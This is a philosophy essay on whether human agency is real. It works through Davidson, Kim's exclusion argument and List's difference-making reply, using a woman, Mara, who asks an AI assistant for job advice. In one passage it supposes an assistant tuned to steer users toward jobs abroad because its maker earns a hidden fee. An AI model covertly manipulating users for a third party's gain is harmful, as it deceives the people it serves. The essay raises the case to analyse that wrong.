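# Whether human agency is a real capacity or a useful fiction, and what follows for protecting it

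## What is asked when people ask whether agency is real

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons, rather than merely undergo events. People routinely ascribe it to one another when they ask why someone did something, thank or blame her for it, and assume that she could have done something else. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say what it consists of, and in recent decades psychologists and neuroscientists have joined them. Some in each field doubt that people have agency in the form they imagine.

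Suppose a firm abroad offers a woman called Mara a job. She describes the offer and her circumstances to an AI assistant and asks whether she should accept. The assistant replies in a few paragraphs, recommending that she does. Mara reads the answer, thinks for a while, and writes to the firm to accept.

Did Mara do something here, or did something merely happen? The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the whole philosophy of action depended on this contrast. *On Action and Integration* (2025), a paper on the philosopher John Hyman's theory, distinguishes things that happen *in* a person, as when her bone marrow makes blood cells, from things that happen *to* her, as when acid burns her skin. Doubts about Mara's decision take both forms. Perhaps her brain determined her decision, and she had no more part in it than in making her blood. Or perhaps the assistant determined it, and it was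 something that happened to her.

Neither doubt applies to agency in the broadest senses of the word. Hyman counts anything with the power to bring about a change as an agent, including cyanide. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, including representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, planning and learning. They see little reason not to call a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner an agent. Mara is plainly an agent in these senses, but people doubt whether she acted for reasons.

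### Agency and four things near it

Mara exercised agency if she accepted the job for a reason, such as wanting challenging work and thinking this job would provide it. If she had sent the firm the same acceptance in her sleep, she would not have exercised agency.

Free will is agency together with some further control over one's choices, and authors differ on how much. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions. The bearer of free will must act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires must be the difference-making causes of what it does. This last condition means that the action occurs when those beliefs and desires are present and, other things being equal, does not occur when they are absent. Mara meets these conditions if she could have declined,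 and would have done so had she not wanted the work. Some sceptics require more, such as control over everything that ever shaped one's character, a standard that List notes no one could meet. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in some of his writings, required less. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church, and Dennett counted the stand as free because Luther was its author. List replies that Luther could have done otherwise, though only by abandoning his values.

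Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons that one would accept on reflection. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them, so someone can want a thing and also want not to act on that want. Suppose Mara accepts because the job title will impress her old classmates, a motive she despises whenever she notices it. She has acted for a reason, but she has not governed herself by a value she would stand behind. Chai and Railton instead use "autonomy" to mean the ability to exercise one's other capacities without external control or intervention. Someone can easily be autonomous in one sense and not the other. Mara could have consulted nobody and still acted from vanity, or she could have followed the assistant's advice to the letter and served the values she holds dearest.

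Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame is fitting. Suppose Mara had promised her brother that she would stay and help look after their father. Whether he may fairly blame her depends on facts about her as well as facts about the promise. List points out that courts hold competent adults to contracts but excuse sleepwalkers, and that many people think this kind of responsibility requires free will.

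Finally, the sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, and this feeling can mislead. Mara may feel that the decision was entirely her own even though the order in which the assistant listed the considerations tipped it, or she may feel swept along even though she weighed everything carefully. Her report of how it felt is some evidence of what happened, but it is not conclusive.

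*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) observes that naturalistic accounts of free will and moral responsibility typically presuppose deliberative agency, the capacity to represent possible courses of action, assess their consequences and choose among them. On such accounts, showing that people lack agency would also show that they lack free will and moral responsibility. But an argument against free will need not count against agency. For example, an argument that people don't control the causes of their own character may rule out free will on a demanding definition, without casting doubt on the claim that Mara took a job because she wanted the work.

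### The causal theory of action

Most philosophers who try to say what acting for a reason involves start from the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson put forward in 1963. It builds on an idea he shared with Elizabeth Anscombe, that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Turning on the light is intentional and alerting the burglar is not, but on Davidson's view these are two descriptions of one event, so the person did both. Likewise, if Mara's message ended the hopes of a friend who, unknown to her, had applied for the same post, then ending them was also something she did, though unintentionally.

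A reason makes the event intentional under one of its descriptions. In Davidson's early account, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some end with a belief that the action will serve it. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, compares the attitude and the belief to the premises of an argument: it is desirable that I have work that stretches me; taking this job will give me such work; so taking this job is desirable. Mara need not have recited this argument, as long as she had attitudes from which she could have reasoned to its conclusion, given the time and an awareness of them.

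Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting *for* that reason. Davidson imagines a cook who wants to improve a stew and believes that sage would do it. He might add sage because he mistakes it for parsley, or because something jogs his hand. Mara could have two good reasons for going abroad, the work and the wish to get away from a former partner, and act on only one of them. On Davidson's account, the reason she acted on is the one that helped cause her action. Anscombe and others objected that the relation between reasons and actions is logical and normative, so reasons cannot be causes, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that Davidson's position became the leading one. Later versions of the theory added intentions as distinct states that guide an action as well as start it.

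Being caused by a reason is not enough to make something an action, as Davidson himself showed in a 1973 paper. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. His reason for letting go caused his hand to open, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. The philosopher Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, contrasts him with an unpractised gunman whose shot misses but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman did not kill in the way he meant to, but he did pull the trigger intentionally. The climber did nothing with his hand that was intentional under any description, so by Davidson's own test he performed no action. The same could happen to Mara.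 She might want the job so badly that her hand jerks while she is still reading and sends the acceptance.

On the full theory, therefore, an event is an action if the right beliefs, desires or intentions cause it *in the right way*. It is hard to say what the right way is. Davidson tried "through a course of practical reasoning" and then wrote that he despaired of spelling the matter out. It does not help to require that the climber's belief and want first produce a further want to loosen his hold, because one can also ask how that want arose and how it moved his hand. Replacing the belief and desire with an intention does not help either. Keil points out that the climber could form the intention to let go and only then lose control of his hands.

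Alvin Goldman proposed leaving the question to neurophysiology. Keil doubts that physiologists could answer it, because he thinks there is no difference in nature between normal and deviant causal chains. He compares them to the main effect and side effects of a medicine, which are distinguished by what the patient wanted. Alfred Mele is more hopeful. He suggests that a physiologist could identify something that goes wrong in the system that controls the climber's movement. He describes agents in whom that system shuts down whenever anything interferes with normal guidance, but leaves open whether human beings work like this.

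People can have a capacity that nobody can define, so the gap does not show that agency is unreal. Davidson declared his own analysis a failure but still held that freedom to act is a causal power. The gap is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to say what is wrong with steering people. An assistant could get Mara to accept by laying out considerations that she then weighs, or by making her too anxious to weigh anything. Her wants and beliefs would be among the causes either way, so the analysis has to rely on the words "in the right way" to distinguish the two cases.

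The theory also fits habits, mental arithmetic and a cat's pounce on a mouse badly, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports wide agreement that it will not unify everything people call action. Some philosophers object that a chain of states causing movements leaves out the agent. But a considered decision about where to live and work is close to the kind of case Davidson had in mind. Under the theory, the question for Mara becomes whether her reasons brought about her acceptance in the right way.

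### Four answers

If agency is an illusion, Mara's acceptance resulted from physical processes that she controlled no more than she controls a reflex, and she is wrong to think that she decided. List attributes a claim of this kind to the sceptics Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky. They argue against free will, and how far their arguments also apply to agency is a separate question.

If agency is a real capacity, Mara did decide. She has beliefs, desires and intentions, and they produced her acceptance in the way that makes it an action. This would be true even if nobody had ever described her in those terms.

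If agency is a pattern that shows up when we look at people in a certain way, then Mara decided in the sense that we can predict and explain her behavior well by treating her as someone with beliefs and goals who acts sensibly on them. Dennett called this way of looking the intentional stance.

If agency is a useful fiction, the sentence "Mara decided to take the job" need not be literally true, but people still have good reason to say it.

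Realists and followers of Dennett thus agree that the sentence is true but disagree about what makes it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, most defenders of the causal theory are realists, who hold that we may ascribe mental states to a being only if it has internal states with the right contents. For Dennett, we may ascribe them if doing so successfully predicts what the being does. The philosopher Richard Joyce points out in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide* that Dennett is not a fictionalist, though readers often take him for one, because he insisted that beliefs and desires exist as abstract things rather than as events in the brain.

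A more common confusion is between calling agency a fiction and calling it a mistake that people should stop making. Joyce separates two kinds of elimination. We can stop believing that a thing exists, and we can stop using the word for it in serious talk. People have done both with the vital force that some biologists once believed in. But the second step does not follow from the first. Someone could agree with the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland that there are no beliefs or desires and still keep talking about them, much as a parent tells the story of Cinderella without believing in fairy godmothers. Joyce is writing about beliefs and desires, but the point also applies to agency because the causal theory explains agency in terms of them.

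The philosopher Fiora Salis describes a fictionalist who thinks that there are no numbers and that mathematical statements are therefore untrue, but who still uses them because they lead reliably from one claim about concrete objects to another. Talk of Mara's decision may be useful in the same way. Her friends can infer from "she decided to take the job because she wanted harder work" that she would refuse an easier post at home, and her new employer can infer that she will show up. Some fictionalists hold that people already use such statements without claiming they are true, while others hold only that people should.

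Fictionalists need not deny that agency exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) distinguishes a thesis about language, that speakers in some area are not best understood as aiming at literal truth, from a thesis about what exists, and one can hold either without the other. The illusion view concerns whether people have agency and leaves open how they should talk about it, so someone who accepts that view could still adopt the fiction.

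### Why the answer might matter

Suppose the company behind the assistant earns a fee whenever a user takes a job abroad, and has tuned the assistant's answers to encourage this. Mara accepts such a job, moves, and is happier than before. Many people would still say the company wronged her. Since it did not leave her worse off, the natural complaint is that it interfered with her making up her own mind. If nobody ever makes up their own mind, it is unclear what the company harmed, and the complaint has to be about something else, such as the hidden fee.

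AI researchers already write as though people have agency to protect. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) offers a way to evaluate how far AI assistants support human agency. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, went further and proposed that AI systems can be safe only if they explicitly optimise for preserving it. In their sketch, a system estimates how people would evaluate each action, adds a term for the action's effect on people's future agency, and picks the action with the highest total. The second term includes a penalty for lost agency, which can be so heavy that no economic gain outweighs it. As a practical stand-in, they suggested checking each proposed action against agreed rights and freedoms, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

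At one point they describe what such a system should optimise as "the agency (e.g. the well-being) of humans", but Mara's case shows that agency and well-being can differ. If agency means well-being, the assistant with the hidden fee did her no harm, whether or not she acts for reasons. If it means her capacity to act for reasons, a designer who wants to penalise its loss must first say what the assistant's answer could take away from her.

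## The view that agency is an illusion

Someone who thinks agency is an illusion could answer that the assistant took nothing from Mara, because she had no agency to lose. Few of the best-known sceptics deny agency itself. Most deny only something close to it, such as conscious will, deserved blame or lasting motives. The argument that bears most directly on agency comes from Jaegwon Kim, who developed it for a different purpose in the philosophy of mind.

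### What the sceptics deny

Derk Pereboom argued in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that people lack the control they would need to deserve praise or blame in a basic sense. In this sense, a person deserves blame simply because she knew an act was wrong and did it anyway, whether or not blaming her does any good. Pereboom argues that if earlier events determined her decision, it resulted from things she couldn't control, and he supports this with thought experiments in which neuroscientists manipulate someone into a decision. He argues that she also lacks the necessary control if her decision was a matter of chance.

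Pereboom accepts that people deliberate. On his view, Mara can sensibly weigh the offer while believing that earlier events have already determined her decision, as long as she does not know what she will decide and thinks that weighing the offer will affect her decision. Perhaps she does not deserve to suffer for breaking her promise to her brother, but she did break it, and she had a reason for doing so.

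The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion from biology in *Determined* (2023). He asks why a person did something and traces the causes back, from the neurons that fired a second earlier to her hormones that morning, her adolescence, her time in the womb, her genes and the culture her ancestors built. He finds no neuron along the way that acted independently of its history, and he challenges believers in free will to produce one. His case is strongest against giving people credit for their characters. If Mara is bold and her brother is timid, she did not make herself bold, and she was lucky if boldness served her well.

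Yet Sapolsky grants that people form intentions and act on them. He asks where those intentions came from. Even if Mara's came entirely from causes outside her, they could still have moved her to write to the firm. Sapolsky's argument therefore counts against free will on a demanding definition, but not against agency.

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, comes closer to denying agency in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). Chater thinks that people don't have the store of hidden beliefs and desires that we usually use to explain their actions. In his view, the brain makes up thoughts and feelings from moment to moment, and we also make up the reasons we give for what we did. He begins with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Because she is a fictional character, she has no true motive to find beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater claims that the same is true of real people. If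 Anna had been real and had survived, her own account of her motives would have been one more interpretation. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people fluently defend choices they never made.

If Chater is right, there may be no fact about whether Mara wanted challenging work last month. That would undermine much of what people say about one another's characters. It would also make autonomy harder to understand, since Mara might improvise different values each time she reflected. But a motive she made up while reading the assistant's answer could still have led her to accept a minute later. Davidson's account requires a reason to exist in time to cause the act, but not to have existed for long. Chater also holds that people build each thought on earlier ones, much as judges build on precedent, which is why their friends can usually predict them.

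### Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation

The psychologist Daniel Wegner denied that the conscious will we feel causes our acts. He set out his theory in a 1999 paper with Thalia Wheatley and then in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). We never observe a thought causing a movement, he argued. We notice the thought and we notice the movement, and we infer that one caused the other when the following conditions hold:

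- *Priority*: the thought comes just before the act.
- *Consistency*: the thought fits the act.
- *Exclusivity*: no rival cause is in view.

This inference produces the feeling of having willed the act. Wegner asks us to imagine knowing, by magic, exactly when a particular tree branch was about to move in the wind. Each time, we would think of the branch moving and then see it move. Before long, he suggests, we would feel that we were moving it.

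Mara thought "I'll take it" just before she replied to the firm. The thought matched her reply, and she saw nothing else that could have caused it, so she felt that she had decided. If the assistant had nagged her for an hour, she would have seen another possible cause and might have felt less strongly that the decision was hers. An assistant that influenced her without her noticing would therefore not weaken that feeling.

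According to Wegner, unconscious processes cause both an act and the thought that comes before it, and we only infer that the thought caused the act. This helps explain why people at a séance can push a table around while sincerely denying it, since each can credit the movement to the others or to a spirit. Wegner argued that conscious thoughts do not cause the acts we attribute to them, relying on his own experiments and on those of Benjamin Libet, who recorded brain activity that began before people reported an intention to move.

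By itself, the theory explains the feeling of will but does not show that the thought had no effect on the act. Priority, consistency and exclusivity are sensible grounds for inferring a cause. A doctor uses similar grounds when she blames a new drug for a rash that appeared soon after the first dose, is of a kind the drug can produce, and has no other obvious explanation. Such inferences are sometimes wrong, but showing that people are generally wrong about their own wills would require evidence that they would have acted the same way without the thoughts.

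Even then, the unconscious processes that led Mara to accept the job might include her desire for harder work and her belief that the job would provide it. Davidson's account does not require her to be aware of them. Wegner's theory therefore counts against agency only if acting for a reason requires a *conscious* thought to cause the action.

The neuroscientist Sam Harris makes a broader claim. "Did I consciously choose coffee over tea? No," he wrote in 2012, adding that events in his brain had made the choice for him and he had merely witnessed it. Part of this is Wegner's point about conscious thought, but Harris also contrasts himself with his brain, as though a choice his brain made could not also be his. *My brain made me do it* (List and Menzies, 2017) traces this kind of scepticism to an argument that Kim made famous.

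### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's target was non-reductive physicalism, the popular view that mental states depend wholly on physical states without being identical to them. His argument has these premises:

1. Mental states depend on physical states, so that Mara could not have differed mentally without some physical difference. Philosophers say that mental states *supervene* on physical ones.
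2. Mental states are not identical to the physical states on which they depend.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless independent causes happen to converge on it, and the effects of mental states do not systematically come about in that way.

Each premise is plausible on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates how mental states depend on brain states with a printed picture of the Mona Lisa, which cannot change unless some of the dots on the page change. Philosophers usually argue that mental states are still distinct from brain states because different brain states can amount to the same mental state. A human and a shark can both be hungry for fish, though their brains differ. Conservation laws support the premise about sufficient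 physical causes, since they seem to leave no room for a separate mind to add energy to the body. Neuroscientists' success in finding the neural processes behind behaviour also supports it.

The premise about double causes needs more care. A house might burn down because someone dropped a match just as lightning struck, when either would have been enough. Such coincidences are rare, whereas people act on their intentions all day. Kim added that a mental state and the brain state beneath it are not independent in the way the match and the lightning are. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *The “Supervenience Argument”* that two causes are independent only if each could have occurred without the other, and the brain state cannot occur without the mental state that depends on it. The exclusion must also cover partial causes. Otherwise one could say that the brain state was sufficient for the act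 and that the mental state contributed to it without being sufficient.

Now suppose that Mara's intention to accept caused her finger to press "send". The movement of her finger is a physical event, so some state of her brain was sufficient to cause it. Her intention depended on that brain state but was not identical to it. If both caused the movement, it had two causes at once, and unlike the match and the lightning, they were not independent. Only one of them can have caused the movement. Since there must be a sufficient physical cause, the intention did not cause it.

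Kim applied the same reasoning to causation between thoughts. Suppose Mara's belief about the job caused her intention to accept it. The intention depends on a brain state, so the belief could cause the intention only by causing that brain state. But the brain state underlying the belief was already sufficient to cause it. On this argument, her weighing of the offer had no effect on her conclusion, just as her conclusion had no effect on her finger.

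List and Menzies turn this into an argument against free will by adding that an action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it. One can also turn it into an argument against agency. On Davidson's account, someone acts for a reason only if the reason helps cause the act, so if mental states cause nothing, nobody acts for a reason.

*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim himself accepted that there are mental causes and therefore rejected non-reductive physicalism. If Mara's intention is identical to the state of her brain, her intention was the only cause. To get from Kim's premises to the illusion view, a sceptic must insist that intentions are distinct from brain states, which is an odd claim for someone who also thinks that people are nothing more than their bodies and brains.

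Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that Kim also relied on an unstated assumption about events. He took an event to be a thing's having a property at a time, so different properties make different events. Someone who thinks a single event in Mara's brain can be both a pattern of firing and an intention would count only one cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think Kim's assumption all but rules out non-reductive physicalism from the start. But a sceptic can grant that there was only one event and still ask which of its properties mattered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a green pear that tips a scale because it is heavy, not because it is green. Perhaps the event in Mara's brain moved her finger because of its electrical properties, and its being an intention mattered no more than the pear's colour.

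### The difference-making reply

To answer the sceptic, one needs a way to tell which properties matter. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, propose that causes are difference-makers, the idea that List later built into his conditions for free will. For a state to be the cause of an act, two conditional statements must be true:

- If the state were present, the act would occur.
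- If the state were absent, the act would not occur.

To evaluate each statement, one considers the possible situations that differ least from what actually happened. A red pear of the same weight would also have tipped the scale, so the pear's green color made no difference. Its weight did make a difference, because a much lighter pear would not have tipped the scale.

Suppose Mara's brain could have been in any of four states as she looked at the "send" button. States m1 and m2 both *realise* the intention to press it, meaning that to be in either state is to have that intention. In m3 she intends to wait until morning, and in m4 she is thinking about dinner. She is in fact in m1, and she presses the button.

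The first conditional is true, because whenever she is in m1 she presses. The second is false. The smallest change that would remove m1, such as one neuron firing a millisecond later, would put her in m2, and she would still press. So m1 did not make the difference, even though it was sufficient for the act.

Her intention passes both tests. She has it in m1 and in m2, and she presses the button in both. Without it she would have been in m3 or m4 and would not have pressed the button. Kim's premise was that a sufficient physical cause rules out any other cause, but here the intention was the cause even though m1 was sufficient.

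The test also rejects causes that are too vague. List and Menzies describe a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more. If a patient took 150 milligrams and was cured, taking at least 150 made the difference. The exact dose is too specific, because 200 would also have cured him, and "more than 50" is too vague, because 100 would have failed. Similarly, "Mara was awake" is too vague to be what made her press, since she would also have been awake in m3.

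Some evidence suggests that real brains work like the one in this example. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. List and Menzies point out that many different sequences of individual firings produce the same average. The same intention can therefore be realised by many different patterns of firing.

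But the average firing rate is also a physical property of the brain. If it is present in m1 and m2 and absent in m3 and m4, it passes both tests, just as the intention does. List and Menzies argue that when the act would still occur despite small changes in how the brain realises the intention, the intention excludes the particular neural state that realises it as a cause. Other physical properties may still make a difference to the act. But to defend agency, it is enough that the physical causes do not exclude the intention.

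If m2 realised the same intention but would not have moved Mara's finger, having the intention would not have been enough for the act in the closest situations, and m1 alone would have made the difference. List and Menzies accept that such cases are possible, and they hold that whether a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action is an empirical question, settled by finding out whether people act when they have the state and do not act when they lack it.

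### Does the reply change what "cause" means?

Kim would have objected that List and Menzies were answering a different question. For him, a cause *produces* its effect, as one billiard ball sets another moving. Mara was in m1, so on this view the neurons firing in m1 drove the muscles in her finger, and what m2 would have done is irrelevant. The difference-making test may show that mentioning Mara's intention is informative, but not that the intention helped produce the movement.

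Kim also thought that a statement about what would have happened otherwise can be true without describing a cause. Without the bang from the gun, there would have been no hole in the wall, yet the bang did not cause the hole. This example is less damaging than it looks, because a silencer would remove the bang and leave the hole, so on a careful reading of the test the bang made no difference.

List and Menzies agree that what produces an effect can be different from what makes a difference to it. When boiling water cracks a flask, the molecules that struck the glass may have produced the crack. But the boiling made the difference, because if those molecules had missed, others would have struck instead. List and Menzies complain, however, that nobody has explained what production is. Kim referred to Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as too basic to define. If production means only that the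 cause guarantees the effect, then a man causes himself not to become pregnant by taking a contraceptive pill. They add that scientists who run a randomised trial measure whether a treatment makes a difference to recovery, and take this as evidence about whether it causes recovery.

Ordinary speech does not settle the dispute. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley 2002) quotes Kim's claim that he needs only a "perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". But most people asked what cracked the flask would say that the water boiled.

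Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, raise a different objection. If Mara's intention caused her finger to move and m1 did not, then a physical event seems to lack a physical cause, which contradicts one of the premises that physicalists most want to keep. Kim's reasoning against mental states now applies to the brain, since Mara would have pressed the button whether or not m1 had occurred. List's co-author Peter Menzies accepted that physical events need not always have *difference-making* physical causes. One can also reply that the premise requires only a sufficient physical condition, which m1 provides. Bermúdez and Cahen reject both replies. The second seems reasonable, though, because conservation laws and brain science support the claim that physical conditions suffice for what happens, even when the intention makes the difference.

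Even if Kim was right about what a cause is, his argument applies far beyond the mind. If what happens at the physical level prevents anything that depends on it from being a cause, then boiling never cracks a flask and a drought never ruins a harvest. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that if physics has no lowest level, the same reasoning implies that there are no causes anywhere. Mara's intention would fail to be a cause only in the sense that boiling does, which is no reason to single out agency as an illusion.

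The sceptic can still make the empirical claim that people's intentions fail the difference-making test. Suppose that an unconscious process led Mara to press "send" and separately gave her the thought "I'll take it". This process would rival her intention as a cause, whereas m1 realises it. She would have pressed the button even without the thought, so her intention would have made no difference. List and Menzies' reply to Kim does not rule out this possibility, which is the one Wegner had in mind.

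### What a denier can still say about Mara

Pereboom and Sapolsky can agree with nearly everything Mara's friends say about her, including that she wanted the work, thought the offer over and accepted it for that reason. They could also say that she let her brother down and should try to put things right with him, though they would not say that she deserves his anger. Chater could say that a thought about challenging work led her to accept, but he would not say that her acceptance revealed what she had wanted all along.

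Wegner could agree that the acceptance was Mara's own act and that her feeling of having decided helped her recognise it as hers, since he thought the feeling of will was useful for keeping track of what one has done. But he would not treat the feeling as proof that her conscious thought had caused her to accept.

A more thorough denier accepts the exclusion argument and also insists that intentions are distinct from brain states. She has to give up "Mara accepted because she wanted the work" as an account of what caused the acceptance. She can still predict that Mara will get on the plane, and that Mara will enjoy the move or regret it. She can also distinguish this acceptance from one Mara might have sent in her sleep, because Mara would have sent that one regardless, whereas awake she would have replied differently if the firm had halved the salary or the assistant had reminded her of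 her father. In drawing this distinction, the denier grants that Mara's beliefs about the job and her actions would have varied together if the facts had been different. She then agrees with List and Menzies about how Mara would have behaved, but disagrees with them about whether that is enough to make Mara's beliefs a cause.

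## The view that agency is a real capacity

Realists about agency can start from the denier's concession that Mara's actions vary with her beliefs. List argues that if we cannot explain what people do without referring to their beliefs and desires, we have good evidence that they really are agents. He set out the main parts of his argument in a 2014 article and in his book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), and later applied it to AI systems.

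Intentional agency is only the first of List's three conditions for free will. The other two are alternative possibilities and causal control. A sceptic can show that people lack free will, as List defines it, by showing that they don't meet any one of these conditions. To show that nobody acts for reasons, she would have to show that people lack either intentional agency or causal control, since on Davidson's account a reason has to help cause the act. List defends causal control with the difference-making reply to Kim. Most of the critics discussed here attack his claim about alternative possibilities.

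### From explanation to reality

Graham (2020), in a review of *Why Free Will Is Real*, describes two threats to the first condition. Eliminative materialists expect science to show that beliefs and desires don't exist, as it showed that angry gods don't cause thunder. Reductive materialists expect beliefs and desires to turn out to be only states of the nervous system. Only eliminative materialists would have to say that nobody acts for reasons, since a desire that turns out to be a neural state is still a desire.

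List's answer to both is that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are better than any that biology, chemistry or physics could put in their place, now or later. They are simpler and cover more of the situations that might have arisen. "Mara accepted because she wanted harder work" applies to every state her brain might have been in while she wanted it and saw the job as a way to get it, whereas a full description of her neurons applies only to the one state she was in.

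List relies on a principle that scientists follow elsewhere, that we should believe in the things our best explanations assume. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetism because assuming them explains so much. Economists, historians and anthropologists explain what people do by assuming that people choose between options based on their goals. Without this assumption, they would have to explain people as we explain air molecules, which go wherever outside forces push them, and it is hard to see how anyone would explain an election that way.

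List treats being explicable as an agent as evidence of agency, not as what makes someone an agent. He compares it to a driving licence, which is good evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. Dennett, by contrast, defined agency in some of his writings by the success of the intentional stance. On List's view, the evidence could mislead, because people explain the behaviour of all sorts of things by attributing goals to them and are sometimes wrong.

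List uses a chess program to show the limits of the evidence for agency. One can say that the program considers the legal moves and picks the one that best serves its goal. But one can explain its moves equally well by a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to exactly one next position. This description doesn't mention goals or choices, so List sees no need to treat the program as a choosing agent. He says the same of a thermostat, which one could describe as "believing" that the room is too cold. He thinks we often have no workable description of human beings that leaves out goals and choices.

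The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. List admits that someone might object to the chess example, because it may be impossible to write down the fixed rule without mentioning the score that the program maximises, in which case the rule still includes a goal. The phrase "no workable description" raises a more serious worry. List says that we could treat an AI system as an agent if it were so complex that other explanations became *practically* infeasible, but what is practical depends on who is explaining. A being with unlimited memory and patience might have a rule that took each state of Mara's brain to the next, just as List has one for the chess program. If we need to speak of Mara's reasons only because we cannot calculate fast enough, that need reflects our limits more than any fact about her.

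List's claim that the person-level explanation is better gives him a stronger reply. Suppose this being wanted to know what all the brain states that would have led Mara to accept had in common. It would have to group those states, and the useful group would be the states in which she wanted the work and thought the job would provide it. The being could predict her next movement without the idea of a desire, but it would need something very like that idea to explain why she would have made the same decision in many slightly different situations. One can group a chess program's states in this way too, though with less gain, which fits List's remark that systems can have the relevant capacities to different degrees.

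### Open choices in a deterministic world

List agrees with many sceptics that a free choice is one where the person could really go either way. Some philosophers hold the weaker view that Mara could have declined as long as she is disposed to decline offers in suitable circumstances. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, reports List's objection to this view. A pianist might be disposed to play a Mozart sonata flawlessly and yet freeze at an audition. She still has the disposition, but List does not think we would normally say that she could have played the sonata there and then.

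If physics is deterministic, however, the complete state of the world at any time allows only one future, and it is hard to see how an agent could have more than one option. List replies that determinism is a claim about what is *physically* possible. To conclude that Mara had no choice, a sceptic also needs what List calls the linking thesis, which says that if only one future is physically possible, then only one course of action is possible for the agent. List thinks this thesis is false.

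Suppose Mara is weighing an offer. She could be in either of two physical states, a1 or a2, with the same beliefs and desires and in the same room. State a1 always leads to a state in which she accepts, and a2 to one in which she declines. A description of Mara as a person does not distinguish a1 from a2, so both count as the same state, A. Either accepting or declining can therefore follow A, although each physical state has only one successor.

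Sekatskaya and Gebharter, in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, set out the general version, which has four parts:

- A physical history *h* assigns a physical state to every moment in time.
- Physics is deterministic if any two possible histories that are the same up to some moment are the same for ever.
- A function σ takes each physical state to the person-level state that it realises, and it may take many physical states to the same one. Applying σ to every state in *h* gives a person-level history.
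- A future is open to an agent at time *t* if some possible person-level history matches hers up to *t* and then contains that future.

On this definition, two histories branch only if they match at every moment until they diverge. Imagine two physical histories that have differed in tiny ways since the beginning of the universe. In both, Mara grows up in the same town, makes her brother the same promise, and on Tuesday evening weighs the offer with the same thoughts in the same order. On Wednesday she accepts in one history and declines in the other. The physical histories don't branch, because they were never the same, but they share one person-level history until Tuesday night, and that history branches on Wednesday.

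The model proves that determinism at one level is consistent with openness at another, but it doesn't settle whether human beings are like this. List's view requires that Mara's complete psychological state, including her past, leave her decision open. It also requires that her intention, once formed, lead to the act however her brain realises that intention. These requirements can both hold if two outcomes are open while she weighs the offer and forming the intention closes one of them.

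List also argues that the person-level sense of "possible" is the right one because social scientists rely on it. When they explain an action, he says, they assume that the agent has several options, evaluates them in light of her goals, and picks one on that basis. We usually want to know why someone did one thing *rather than* another, and in asking this, we assume that there was another thing to do. So if we accept these explanations as our best, we should also accept that the options exist. List thinks that people can have options and still be predictable. Friends who know that he dislikes alcohol can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

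### Is the openness only ignorance?

An obvious objection is that while Mara was in A on Tuesday night, her brain was also in one particular physical state. If that state was a1, she was going to accept. Sekatskaya and Gebharter call this the collapse argument, because the futures that seemed open collapse into one. They point out that, on List's definitions, a future can count as open to Mara even when she cannot reach any physical state that could realise it. They find this absurd, since nobody can be in a psychological state without also being in one of the physical states that realise it.

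Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022), in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, put the objection as a dilemma about what A stands for. A may stand for what Mara can tell about her own situation. She cannot tell a1 from a2, so for all she knows she may accept or decline. But only one of the two was ever going to happen, so her freedom would be an illusion. Or A may stand for what she can bring about. Then, even if she is in a1, she must be able to reach b2. She would have to make b2 follow from a1, give b2 a different past, or jump out of her own physical history into another one, and nobody can do any of these.

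List has replied to objections of this kind. He says that indeterminism at the higher level means only that a person-level state does not settle which person-level states come after it. A critic who points to the underlying physical state "merely reasserts the already known fact" that physics is deterministic. Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's model is indeterministic in this sense, but they add two assumptions that they consider almost too obvious to argue for: at any time there is exactly one actual physical state and one actual person-level state, and the person-level state depends on the physical one. It follows that the *actual* person-level history can go only one way.

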